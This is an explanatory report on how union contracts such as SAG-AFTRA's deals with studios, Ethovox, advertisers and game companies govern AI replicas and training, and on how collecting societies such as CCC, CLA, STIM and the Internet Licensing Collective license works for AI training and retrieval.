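- Studios may digitally alter a performance without fresh consent if they stay within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". "Scripted" now means a script that the performer received by the last day she performed the scene. Under the old wording, a producer could rewrite the scene after she had gone home and argue that the new version was "scripted".
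- For an independently created replica, the studio must pay at least the rate for a day's acting. It must also pay residuals, the fees for reruns and other reuse, if a human performer in the role would have earned them. In 2023 the parties left the price to individual negotiation.
- From July 2027, studios starting a new film or series will need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. Before that, they don't.
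- A producer that transfers a replica to another company stays responsible for how that company uses it, unless the union approves the new owner.

Producers must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but they don't have to volunteer it.

The rule on strikes matters most to the union's own case. When a studio needs a performer's consent to use her replica, it may not use the replica during a strike if she could refuse to work. Otherwise the studio could keep filming with replicas of striking performers, and a strike would no longer be much of a threat.

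The union has less control over synthetics, which are AI-generated performers that viewers can't recognise as any real person, so the studio needs no one's consent. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress" that its makers publicised in 2025. Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to propose what became known as the "Tilly Tax". A production that used a synthetic would pay into a fund as much as it would have paid a union member for the role, which would remove most of the saving on wages. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, two studio sources said the idea was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical.

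The two sides agreed on a test instead. Studios stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role that a human would otherwise play, unless the synthetic brings "significant additional value" to the film. It must add that value over both a real performer in person and a replica of that performer. The comparison with a replica makes the test demanding, because if a stunt is too dangerous for an actor, a replica of that actor can usually do it, and she must consent and be paid. Before using a synthetic, the producer must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human would have earned.

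The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". The value has to be to the film, so lower wages alone probably don't count, though an arbitrator could decide otherwise. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that this uncertainty is a deterrent because a studio can't know in advance how an arbitrator will rule. He expects the process to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit into the shooting schedule. The delay could well put off a producer who wants a cheap extra character. It may matter less to a studio that is planning a whole series around a synthetic lead and has time to wait and more to gain.

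The test also applies only to companies that signed the contract. Other companies can make films with synthetics without notifying anyone, and the developer whose model generated the synthetics has no obligations to the union under a contract between the union and the studios.

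## Union contracts with AI developers, advertisers and game companies

SAG-AFTRA also signs contracts directly with AI companies, and some of these contracts permit training. On 28 October 2024 the union announced terms with Ethovox, a start-up that voice actors own and run, for building a "foundational voice model", a general speech model trained on many people's recordings. The model doesn't sound like any one of them, and the public doesn't use it directly. To make a digital replica of one actor, a developer trains the general model further on that actor's recordings.

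The replica rules in the Hollywood studio contracts wouldn't help the people whose voices are used to train the general model, because nobody can recognise those voices in its output. They need contract terms that cover the training itself.

### What the Ethovox agreement permits

Under SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement*, Ethovox recognises the union as the bargaining representative of every performer it employs to create the model. The company pays a performer at least $563 for the first hour of recording and $148 for each further half hour, and adds 18.75% for the union's health and retirement plans. In exchange, it may use the recordings to create the model while the agreement is in force.

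Performers also share at least 3.6% of the gross revenue from licensing, selling or using the model, in proportion to the hours of audio each has in it. Dividing the money by hours avoids measuring how much each recording improved the model, which is technically very hard, but performers earn as much for an hour of dull reading as for an hour of fine acting. If a customer pays in something other than money, Ethovox owes the same percentage of the payment's estimated value. The screenwriters' clause on training licences has no such rule.

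The performer's consent lasts as long as Ethovox uses the model, and the agreement has no clause that lets her withdraw it. A narrator who changes her mind after a year keeps receiving her share but can't withdraw her recordings. Irrevocable consent would not meet the GDPR's standard. But performers give it more freely than studio actors consent to replicas, because the job consists only of training a model, and a voice actor who doesn't want to do that can turn it down.

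If Ethovox sells or transfers its rights in the model, the performers' consent lapses until the buyer accepts the same obligations and SAG-AFTRA approves the buyer's agreement "in its complete and sole discretion". So if a large developer wanted to buy the model, the union could demand a bigger share or refuse outright, whatever the individual performers thought. Ethovox also can't use the recordings for anything else without bargaining separately with the union.

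The sale clause has weaknesses. Although one sentence mentions licensees, an ordinary licence to a customer doesn't seem to need the union's approval, so performers have little control over who uses the model. Selling the whole company, rather than just the model, might not trigger the clause. The agreement also doesn't require anyone to delete the model if consent lapses, so the union would have to pursue the buyer or Ethovox to stop its use.

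Similar rules cover old recordings, whose rights may belong to the voice actors' former clients. Wherever a recording came from, Ethovox may use it only with express written consent from the performer, or from the estate if the performer has died. A publisher therefore couldn't sell Ethovox its audiobooks without the narrators' consent, whereas Informa sold Microsoft access to its authors' research without consulting them. The narrator negotiates a fee of at least the rate for a one-hour session and receives the same share of revenue. That minimum is low, since ten hours of old audio could cost as little as $563.

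Voice actors in general didn't vote on the agreement. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the union's committee for corporate and educational work approved it first, and then the National Executive Committee did. It applies only to performers who work for Ethovox, and they can ask for better terms but can't accept worse ones. It covers work in the United States or under American law, so performers elsewhere depend on their own unions, such as Equity in Britain.

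### What a performer would earn

Suppose a performer records ten of the model's 1,000 hours of audio, and Ethovox earns $2 million from the model. The performers' pool is 3.6% of that, or $72,000. She contributed 1% of the hours, so she receives $720.

Her recording fees are much larger. Ten hours in one session would bring $563 plus eighteen half hours at $148, or $3,227. Five sessions of two hours, which would be easier on the voice, would bring $4,295. The model would have to earn about $9 million for her share to match even the lower fee. Her share also shrinks as more recordings are added to the model. If Ethovox added 1,000 hours of old recordings and revenue stayed the same, she would get $360.

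For most performers, this is a recording job with a small royalty, unless the model sells very well. It's also unclear how much revenue counts when Ethovox sells a product that includes the general model as only one component.

The union can hire an accountant to check all the performers' payments at once, which no performer would do alone for a payment of $720. Ethovox must send the union quarterly reports on the sources and amount of revenue, and must open its unredacted books within 90 days if the union asks. Late payments incur penalties that can eventually double the amount due, and the union can demand financial guarantees from the company.

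Disputes between the union and Ethovox go to arbitration only if they involve $250,000 or less. If the model earned more than about $6.9 million, the 3.6% pool would exceed that limit, and a disagreement over the whole pool would presumably end up in court, which usually costs more and takes longer.

### After the agreement's expiry date

SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Ethovox was to expire automatically on 31 October 2025 unless both sides extended it. Neither seems to have announced an extension, though they may have agreed to one privately. Neither seems to have announced a finished model either, and in September 2025 SAG-AFTRA's website still described Ethovox as "building" one. There is no public evidence that any performer has received a share of revenue under the agreement.

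If the agreement was not extended, the position of anyone who had already recorded depends on whether Ethovox had finished its model. Ethovox could create a model from the recordings only during the term of the agreement, so it would probably need a new agreement to continue training. If the model was finished, Ethovox could keep using it and should keep paying, because the agreement ties both the consent and the revenue share to the period of use. A struggling company might still dispute the duty to pay, because the agreement's examples of terms that outlive it include late fees and arbitration but not the revenue share.

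### Replica Studios and the members who objected

Before its agreement with Ethovox, SAG-AFTRA announced a similar deal in January 2024 with Replica Studios, an Australian company that sold AI voices to game makers. Members could let the company make a digital replica of their voice and license it for use in games. According to Game Developer, a trade publication, the deal also set a three-year limit on the use of recordings in foundational models and other training, and required that performers be paid for that use. The company had to delete a performer's replica once the project or contract ended.

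That three-year limit is stricter than Ethovox's consent, which lasts as long as the model is in use. After three years, Replica would have had to stop using the model or get new permission.

SAG-AFTRA described the deal as "approved by affected members of the union's voiceover performer community", but prominent game actors said publicly that they had known nothing about it. PC Gamer's *Actors union SAG-AFTRA announces ethical AI agreement with Replica* quoted one complaint in its headline, "nobody in our community approved this". The critics it named included Shelby Young, Chris Hackney and Elias Toufexis, who voiced the hero in two *Deus Ex* games. The magazine added that the critics were a sizeable group but not everyone, and it attributed much of the anger to how little the union had explained. The union then published the full terms.

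Actors who would never have worked with Replica minded the agreement even though no actor had to take part. The union acknowledged that the terms would inform its talks with the big game companies, where it was bargaining for all of them. A price or time limit that a few volunteers had accepted could become the starting point for everyone. Cheap licensed voices could also take work from actors who refused to license theirs. The dispute resembles the one over the Society of Authors' charter.

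The union was more specific about approval when it announced its next deals, with Narrativ and Ethovox, and named the committees that had agreed to them. It also accepted a clause barring either side from citing the Ethovox agreement as a precedent, which should at least formally limit the spillover that worried Replica's critics.

Replica's three-year limit was never tested, because the company closed its service on 30 June 2025, about a year and a half after the announcement. MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* (2025) reports that Replica blamed competition and its failure to become profitable, while bigger companies such as ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Microsoft were investing heavily in synthetic speech. Replica was looking for a buyer when it closed, and a clause like Ethovox's, under which consent lapses on a sale, would matter most to performers in that situation.

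### Advertisers need the union's consent to train

In the Ethovox and Replica deals, the union set the terms and each performer chose whether to take part. Under the Commercials Contracts, which cover American television, radio and online advertising, an advertiser may not use performances to train generative AI, or let anyone else do so, "without consent of the Union". SAG-AFTRA and the Joint Policy Committee, which negotiates for advertisers, agreed these terms for 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2028 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

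A car maker that wants to license old advertisements to the developer of a video generator has to ask SAG-AFTRA for consent. An actor who appears in the advertisements can't stop the deal if the union agrees, and can't approve it alone if the union refuses. The rule covers both old and new performances, as long as the training happens after the new terms took effect.

SAG-AFTRA (2025) described the rule to members as a guarantee that nobody could train AI on performers' data "without consent", which members could easily have taken to mean their own consent. The clause sets no price for permission and doesn't specify how the union should decide or how it should divide any money among the actors in the footage. The Ethovox agreement specifies both the decision process and the division in detail, requiring each performer's consent and dividing the money by hours.

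Even so, the union's position is far stronger here than with the film studios, which only have to notify it of some training licences and discuss them. The advertisers may have given up little with this concession, since a commercial normally runs for no more than 24 months and they make their money from selling products, not from licensing old footage.

The largest gap in the ban probably arises when an advertiser sells its commercials. The contracts let it transfer the rights to another company, after which the seller is no longer responsible under the AI rules for what happens to the commercials. The buyer must sign its own agreement, but the new AI wording there concerns digital replicas, so a buyer could argue that it is free to train on the footage. The union would presumably answer that the training ban still applies. The ban also covers only generative AI, so an advertiser could use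 the commercials to train software that predicts which advertisements people skip. Nor does it apply to a developer that copies the commercials from YouTube without asking the advertiser.

The contracts' rules on replicas give the individual performer much more say. An advertiser that wants to make one should normally ask at least 48 hours ahead. If it first asks her during the shoot and she refuses in good faith, it can drop her from the job but must pay her for that day. The contracts also give examples of what counts as a "reasonably specific description" of the replica's use, which the film contract leaves vague. In one example, an actress agrees that her replica may float in a yoghurt advertisement to show how light the yoghurt is. Her consent also covers a scene where she rides a magic carpet, but not one where she meditates on a mountain.

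Each new commercial with the replica earns her 1.5 session fees, one of which can count towards the fees she gets when the commercial runs. When its right to keep the replica ends, the advertiser must delete every copy and certify to her that it has done so. There is no matching duty to delete a model trained in breach of the training clause.

The union also limits a member's own consent. Its membership rules forbid members to let anyone use their replica in a production that should be under a union contract but isn't. By joining, a member gives up the freedom to license her face to a non-union advertiser.

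A year before the film studios rejected the "Tilly Tax", advertisers accepted a similar arrangement. Advertisers may not use a synthetic performer mainly to save money. If a synthetic performer appears with at least one human actor, the advertiser pays the union's benefit plans 1.5 session fees plus the fees a human would have earned from the advertisement's use. If every performer is synthetic, the two sides negotiate a contribution, "if any".

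### Contracts that deal only with replicas

In August 2024, SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace where performers license replicas of their voices for audio advertisements. Before using a voice, a brand must name the product and show the performer the draft advertisement, and the performer can refuse. Performers set their own prices above a union minimum and can exclude categories of advertising, such as gambling or politics. If a performer leaves, Narrativ must delete both the replica and the recordings used to make it.

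Making the replica involves training on her recordings, but only to reproduce her own voice. That makes it possible to grant permission one use at a time and to take it back, which Ethovox's performers can't do. A company can delete one person's replica without affecting anybody else's, whereas a general model mixes everybody's recordings together.

The game companies' agreement followed a strike of almost a year. According to TRT World, it covers companies including Activision, Electronic Arts and Take 2. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025) reports that members approved it with 95% of the vote. Pay rose 15.17% immediately, with a further 3% rise in each of three years.

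According to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement*, a game company pays one session fee for every 300 lines a voice replica generates, at roughly ten words a line. Performers also receive a report of how the company has used their replica, which the union plans to check for breaches. Consent ends if the use departs from the description the performer agreed to. Slator reports that it also ends automatically if the union strikes, but GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* describes this as a right that performers can use. Performers who must suspend consent themselves may come under pressure not to.

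Game companies can also build a replica of an actor who never recorded for them. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) explains that the companies may use material made outside the games contract, or type the performer's name into a generative AI tool. The performer negotiates her own pay for this. Advertisers who prompt a tool with a performer's name, photograph or recording to create a synthetic performer also need her consent, but they owe her at least the minimum session fee.

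Typing an actor's name into an AI tool reproduces her voice or likeness only if the tool's developer has already trained it on recordings or pictures labelled with that name. So the game company may have to pay the actor for the new performance, while the developer that trained on her voice owes her nothing under the contract.

It's unclear whether the games agreement also stops companies from training a general voice model on lines their actors have recorded. The most widely reported terms concern replicas. The union's bargaining chart from May 2025, *IMA Comparison Chart* (2025), records a tentative agreement on a definition of "generative AI" almost identical to the advertisers'. The definition leaves out conventional tools, such as those for animating characters.

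The contracts compare as follows on training:

| Contract | Training a general model | Whose permission | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethovox (2024) | Allowed, for a fee and a share of revenue | Each performer, on the union's terms | Lapses if Ethovox sells its rights, until the union accepts the buyer |
| Replica Studios (2024) | Allowed, for payment | Each performer, on the union's terms | After three years |
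| Commercials Contracts (2025) | Banned unless the union agrees | The union | Nothing specified |
| Narrativ (2024) | Not part of the announced terms, which cover replicas | Each performer, for each advertisement | When the performer leaves |
| Video games (2025) | Unclear | Each performer, for replicas | For replicas, during a strike or if the use changes |

SAG-AFTRA's other 2024 contracts are also mostly about replicas. The union's AI timeline describes an agreement that requires record labels to get a singer's consent before releasing a recording with a copy of her voice, and an animation contract with similar protections. Up to January 2025, the timeline lists three deals with AI companies (Replica, Narrativ and Ethovox) and none with a large developer.

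Ethovox had a commercial reason to sign, because it was selling a model it called "fully consented". A large developer that has already trained on recordings from the web, and believes this was legal, would be agreeing to pay for something it now gets free. The union also can't put much pressure on such a company, because a strike would have little effect on a developer that never hired actors.

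## The case for collecting societies that license their members' works

Collecting societies, which license many rightsholders' works together, can sell permissions that an AI developer may legally need. This gives them power even over a developer that has never hired an actor and would hardly be affected by a strike. Music societies have long sold such licences to broadcasters. The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), an American society for books, journals and articles, has sold them for photocopying and similar uses since 1978.

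The main argument for collecting societies is that they make licensing cheaper. Copyright Clearance Center's *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026) gives the example of a radio station that broadcasts hundreds of songs a day and, without a society, would have to negotiate with every rightsholder in every song. If 20 AI companies each wanted text from the same 3,000 publishers, they would need 60,000 contracts. Through a society they would need 3,020, one with each company and one with each publisher. Ten minutes of negotiation per sale isn't worthwhile for a musician whose track sells for €1, but she could reasonably spend that long joining a society that will offer the track to every developer.

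### How a blanket licence works

The process has six steps, whether the customer is a radio station or an AI company.

1. Rightsholders join and give the society a mandate to license certain rights. If the mandate is exclusive, only the society may license those rights. If it's non-exclusive, members can also sell directly.
2. The society sets or negotiates a tariff. A broadcaster typically pays a share of its revenue, and an office might pay according to its number of staff. GEMA's *Two components*, the German music society's proposal for AI, justifies a share for songwriters on the ground that AI companies' earnings stem from their work.
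3. The customer buys a blanket licence, pays one fee and may use everything in the society's repertoire for the permitted purposes. A station can play a song released that morning without asking anyone.
4. The customer reports what it used. A station can send its playlists. Nobody logs every page that goes through a photocopier, so societies survey a sample of schools or offices instead.
5. The society deducts its running costs. Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which collects for British publishers, keeps a little over 5%, according to Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*.
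6. The society divides the rest among its members under rules they have accepted.

The customer doesn't need to know whose work it is using, and members don't approve each use. This saves everyone time, but in the pure form of this arrangement, a member who has agreed to AI licensing can't refuse a particular buyer. An author who would license work to a medical research company but not to a chatbot maker has to accept both or stay out.

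### Permission to train and permission to retrieve

*IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (Publishers' Licensing Services, 2026), an account of a British publishing conference, separates AI training from two other uses. In the simplest, an employee pastes an article into a chatbot and asks for a summary. News reports often miss this distinction and describe any payment from an AI company to publishers as a licence for AI training.

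The other is retrieval. Suppose someone asks an AI search tool who won a local election. The tool searches an index of web pages and copies a few relevant passages into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them, perhaps with a link. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and basing an answer on sources this way is often called grounding. Retrieval does not change the model's weights. The operator can log each page it retrieves, as a radio station logs songs, and can delete a publisher's pages from the index if the publisher leaves.

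In training, the developer uses the text to adjust the model's weights, and afterwards has no simple record of which texts contributed to which answer. So the societies' old method of counting uses fits retrieval much better than training.

The market is also moving towards retrieval. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) presents Rob Kelly's tally of deals, in which he finds that training is becoming less common. A publisher can therefore be paid under an AI licensing deal that doesn't include permission to train on its articles.

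### The Copyright Clearance Center's licences

One of the two main AI permissions that the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) sells to businesses is part of its Annual Copyright License, which companies already bought so that staff could share articles. The license has included AI rights since July 2024, according to Publishers Weekly. These rights are broad but cover only internal use. A drug company can fine-tune an assistant on journal articles and let its chemists question it, but can't offer that assistant to hospitals. CCC extended similar internal rights to American colleges from 1 July 2026, according to Knowledgespeak's *Copyright Clearance Center adds internal AI reuse rights to Higher Education License*.

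Copyright Clearance Center's AI Systems Training License covers products for people outside the licensee's organisation. The customer guide, *AI Systems Training License*, lists every stage of training, from building a foundation model to later fine-tuning, and gives a public chatbot as an example of a permitted product. The licence excludes retrieval and prompting, so a developer that trains a chatbot under it needs another licence to let the chatbot look up articles.

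The licence also grants only rights and doesn't supply the works themselves. The customer must already have acquired them lawfully, and the licence doesn't authorise scraping. The trained model may produce short quotations and summaries, but the licence doesn't cover outputs that are substantially similar to a work or "in the style of" an author. Copyright doesn't normally protect style, so the restriction on style goes beyond what an author could demand in court, although it binds only companies that buy the licence.

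Copyright Clearance Center's *AI Systems Training License* (2026), a leaflet inviting publishers to take part, describes the scheme as voluntary and non-exclusive for rightsholders, who receive royalties electronically. The society doesn't seem to have published the training licence's price, the names of any buyers or the amount it has paid out under the scheme.

### The British generative AI licence

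In Britain the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells licences for text, and its two member organisations pass on the money. PLS pays publishers, and ALCS, the writers' society that surveyed its members in 2024, pays authors.

Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025) explains that Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) licences issued or renewed from 1 May 2025 let staff in companies and public bodies use works as prompts, with limits on what they do with the results. The CLA told the UK Parliament in written evidence that it would follow this with a more expensive version that included retrieval.

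The Copyright Licensing Agency's licence for developers covers training, fine-tuning and retrieval, but only for text. The agency originally planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025. In December 2025, Serena Dederding of the agency told a UK Parliament committee that it hoped to launch the licence in the next year.

The first phase opened in March 2026. Any publisher could join, whether or not it was already a member of PLS (Tobitt, 2026, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*). Works are included only if their publishers opt in. Developers will get legal permission to use the works and access to an online store of them (Compare the Cloud, *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*). That could make the British licence more useful than CCC's to a small developer with no library of its own.

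The collective licence may still have no customers. PLS's account of the autumn conference calls collective licensing a "possible route" for publishers, and mentions no buyer, price or payment. If money does come, authors have a society of their own to collect their share, which many others lack. Under a scheme that pays only publishers, authors would depend on each publisher to pass some of the money on.

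### STIM's licence for music

In September 2025 the Swedish music society STIM launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music, which covers training. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose customers make covers and AI-generated songs. To decide who gets paid, STIM relies on Sureel, whose software estimates which human-made works influenced each AI output. *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of such societies, says this makes revenues auditable in real time. But the audit can only be as good as Sureel's estimates, because a trained model contains no record of which songs influenced an output.

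STIM's licence covers far less than the full catalogue of its 100,000 members, although Desmarais (2025) reported that STIM had signed on their behalf. According to RouteNote, the licence applies only to works whose creators explicitly agreed, and the pilot includes "only a limited number of works". STIM represents songwriters and music publishers, so a developer that trains on recordings also needs permission from the record labels.

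Music Business Worldwide reported that any AI company that meets STIM's criteria can apply for a licence. STIM doesn't appear to have published the rate Songfox pays or the total paid to songwriters. Songwriters who consent have been asked properly, but it's too early to tell whether they will earn much.

### The licence Yahoo bought

More than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms launched the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) on 12 November 2026. Its first commercial licensee was Yahoo's AI answer tool, Scout. The ILC was previously called the RSL Collective, after Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets websites state their terms to crawlers in machine-readable form.

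Schwartz (2026) reported in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* that Yahoo is paying to use publishers' content in Scout's answers. The announcement does not mention training a general model. Yahoo pays a blanket fee set as a percentage of revenue, and the percentage rises as revenue grows, so a new company would start on a lower rate. Guaglione (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* that the ILC's co-founder Doug Leeds declined to reveal how much Yahoo pays.

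Publishers join the ILC for free, choose which licences to accept and keep any direct deals, according to a report on a Japanese media-industry site (久遠, 2026, *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*). The ILC's running costs are to stay at or below 10%. Before the ILC changed its name, its head of partnerships, John Boyden, said that a publisher could join one month and leave the next (Veseling, 2026, *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*). That flexibility is realistic for retrieval, where leaving can end the use.

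The first sale is weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because Yahoo already belonged to the collective when the group launched as RSL in September 2025, according to Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content*. So did Reddit, which licenses posts written by its users. A blanket licence that pays Reddit relies on the company's permission as a publisher, and the people who wrote about their illnesses have no mandate to give or withhold.

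Unlike collecting societies, some trade associations negotiate a licence but let each member decide whether to sign it. Digiday reported that the News/Media Alliance, which represents American publishers, negotiated a template contract of this kind with the AI company Bria for retrieval. The Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) describes a similar opt-in licence with ProRata, an AI search company. ProRata pays publishers 50% of its revenue, divided according to how often their content contributes to answers. This is the clearest public price in the field, although half of a small company's revenue may not be much money.

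| Licence | Training a general model | Retrieval | Rightsholders | Publicly named buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC Annual Copyright License | Internal use only | Internal use only | Voluntary | None known for AI |
| CCC AI Systems Training License | Yes, including public products | No | Voluntary | None known |
| CLA generative AI licence | Yes, text only | Yes, text only | Opt-in | None known |
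| STIM | Yes, for music | Not described | Opt-in | Songfox |
| ILC licence with Yahoo | Not announced | Yes, in Scout's answers | Opt-in | Yahoo |

### Dividing the money

Suppose an AI search company pays a society $1 million for a year. The society keeps 10%, which leaves $900,000 for 1,000 publishers. Under an equal split each publisher gets $900.

Now suppose the search tool used the publishers' pages 9 million times that year. Under a split by usage, each use would be worth 10 cents. A national newspaper with 900,000 uses would receive $90,000, a beekeeping site with 2,000 would receive $200, and a site the tool never used would receive nothing.

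The ILC's rules go further and also consider how the tool used the page. Using an article to check a fact may earn less than displaying its election results with credit to the publisher, according to an extract quoted by Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. The ILC's actual weights don't seem to be public, so this example gives three points to a displayed and credited use and one to a background check. If the 9 million uses are split evenly between the two kinds, they total 18 million points, worth 5 cents each. The example also assumes that the newspaper's uses were all displayed with credit and the beekeepers' were all background checks.

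| Publisher | Equal split | Split by number of uses | Split by weighted uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | $900 | $90,000 | $135,000 |
| Beekeeping site | $900 | $200 | $100 |
| Site never used | $900 | $0 | $0 |

Splitting the money equally costs little to administer, but a publisher could collect ten shares by registering ten small websites. Usage is a fairer measure of what the search company got for its money, but paying by usage would send most of the money to publishers that may be large enough to negotiate alone. The owner of the beekeeping site has little reason to care about $100, though Boyden would answer that most publishers now receive effectively nothing.

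If the same $1 million had bought training rights, the society would have no uses to count. It could pay by the quantity of text, as SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Ethovox paid voice actors by the hour. A newspaper that supplied 2% of the words would get $18,000, regardless of how much its articles improved the model. The society could instead pay according to estimated influence, as STIM does, but its members would have to trust the estimate.

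### Why large developers have mostly stayed away

None of the largest model developers seems to have bought a collective licence to train a general model, although CCC's licence explicitly allows such training. They do pay for content. Speakers at the Independent Publishers Guild's autumn conference put known revenue from licensing data for AI at $3.2 billion since 2023, according to Publishers' Licensing Services. But the largest developers have mostly bought directly from big rightsholders. The societies' mandates are non-exclusive, so a developer can sign deals with the twenty publishers it most wants and ignore the other members.

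The law professor Matthew Sag argues that any one work adds almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so only large collections are worth negotiating over, and few owners have them. Even the largest collections are small compared with the training data. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3.

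This is a strong argument against relying on direct deals, but pooling publishers' work weakens it. If 3,000 publishers each wrote as much as the Times, which they don't, they would need about 105 years to write as much text as Llama 3 was trained on. The ILC also says it can offer billions of existing web pages. At an assumed 1,000 tokens a page, 3 billion pages would hold 3 trillion tokens, a fifth of Llama 3's training text, which is too little to replace scraping but not negligible.

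Sag also rejects a music-style society for AI because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model. The societies can reply that they have always divided some money by approximation, for example by using photocopying surveys. Those surveys count real copies, though, and there is nothing equivalent to count inside a model. Still, rough division is mainly a problem among members, and it wouldn't prevent a developer from buying a licence.

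It is less clear why a developer would want a collective licence. Many American developers believe that training is lawful without permission, and in *Bartz v. Anthropic* a court found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, though it treated the retention of pirated copies separately. PLS counts more than 55 publishing-related AI cases, with mixed results, and presents a clear licence as a way to avoid the uncertainty. That has some value to a cautious bank or university, but a developer that has already trained its models and set money aside for lawsuits may reasonably decide to wait for the courts.

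A company that asks permission also competes with others that don't. *GPT-NL respects copyright*, a Wolters Kluwer legal blog post on a Dutch model built with rightsholders' cooperation, examines how much that policy reduced the model's performance and whether the rightsholders will be paid at all.

The societies' best reply is that AI tools that retrieve articles to answer questions need current news, which publishers can still withhold. Brookings makes a similar point, that AI systems depend on a continuing supply of good human writing and that publishers have more power than they use. Enforcement was the weakness, as AI companies had yet to comply with the RSL standard in November 2025, according to Digiday. By April 2026 Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web pages for many publishers, had signed up to use the standard to validate crawlers. If they block crawlers that haven't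 paid, AI search companies that refuse to pay will lose access to those publishers' new work. Blocking doesn't affect text that developers have already copied.

The societies also say that large developers were never their only market. The CLA designed its training licence for the smaller rightsholders that direct deals leave out, and it sells workplace licences to ordinary employers. This is a fair defence of the workplace licences, which may well bring in steady money. It does little to defend licensing for general models, because the companies that train the largest ones aren't buying licences.

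Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, according to Guaglione. It based this on the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic and on how models improve with more training data. The licence announced the same day covered Yahoo's answers. Hopes for much larger payments depend on OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither has announced that it will join.

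Another drawback of a voluntary licence, for a developer that wants legal safety, is that it covers only the society's members. After paying every society in this section, the developer could still face a claim from a novelist who never joined one, and it would have no permission from the people who write restaurant reviews. Only the law can close that gap, by extending a society's licence to outsiders or by imposing a statutory licence on everyone.

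## Licences and settlements that bind people who never joined

Since the early 1960s, the Nordic countries have let a collecting society's licence cover authors who haven't joined it. Their parliaments allowed this because broadcasters wanted to use songs and poems without tracing every author. Norway and Spain have both tried to adapt the idea to AI training. India has proposed a licence that no author could refuse. In the United States, a court has approved a settlement that binds the owners of nearly half a million books, including some who never heard of it.

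### How an extended collective licence works

Suppose a national library wants to train a language model on texts by 10,000 writers, of whom 7,000 belong to a collecting society.

1. The society shows that it represents enough of the field to negotiate for all of it. In Norway, a government office decides whether it does.
2. The society and the library negotiate a licence, for €1 million in this example. Either side can still walk away.
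3. The law extends the licence to the other 3,000 writers. They had no vote on the fee, but they can't sue the library for anything the licence permits.
4. The society publicises the licence before the library starts using the texts.
5. Outsiders who object can opt out. If 200 do, the library must leave out their work.
6. The society pays the remaining outsiders on the same terms as its members. With equal shares and no running costs, all 9,800 writers get €102.

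The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) lets member states set up such schemes under Article 12. A state can extend the licence itself or presume that the society represents outsiders, according to the Irish Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation's *Summary Articles of Directive (EU) 2019/790*. Either way, the scheme must include four safeguards:

- The society's own mandates must make it sufficiently representative of the rightsholders in that type of work, and for the rights it is licensing.
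- All rightsholders must get equal treatment, including in the terms of the licence.
- Outsiders must be able to exclude their works easily and effectively, at any time.
- Publicity must start a reasonable time before anyone uses the works, though nobody has to notify each rightsholder individually.

Article 12 also confines these schemes to well-defined uses where asking each rightsholder is so impractical that a deal is unlikely. Old newspaper articles by thousands of freelancers should qualify, but recent academic books might not, since Cambridge University Press managed to ask 20,000 of its authors. The extension applies only within the country that grants it, so a Spanish licence couldn't authorise copying in a Californian data centre.

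In the Nordic countries, the usual justification for binding outsiders is representativeness. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that if a society's members have accepted the terms, the terms should as a starting point be acceptable to others in the same position. This is a good argument about price, because a novelist outside the society probably wants much the same fee as a member. It is a weaker argument for licensing the work at all, since some writers may have stayed out because they didn't want to license theirs. Some scholars class the extension of a licence to non-members as a limit on copyright, which seems a more accurate description of what happens to a writer who has never heard of the society.

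Equal pay is also hard to deliver to people the society can't find. In the example, the society owes the 2,800 remaining outsiders about €286,000. If it can't trace half of them, €143,000 stays in its account. Under EU rules on collecting societies, money that a society still can't distribute after about three years becomes "non-distributable", and the members' assembly decides how to use it. The members therefore have little financial reason to search hard for outsiders.

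### Norway's national language models

In December 2025 the Norwegian government, through its National Library, agreed to pay to train Norwegian and Sami language models on newspapers. Kopinor, the Norwegian society for published texts, signed on behalf of the country's media businesses and calls the agreement the first of its kind internationally. It covers newspaper content more than a year old. The National Library says the cutoff is rolling, so a model released in June 2027 could be trained on articles published up to June 2026.

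Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026) also rules out specialised models that can deliver media and news services, so newspapers are not helping to build a direct competitor. Their most recent reporting stays out of the training data. A typical blanket licence gives members no such control over what their work is used for.

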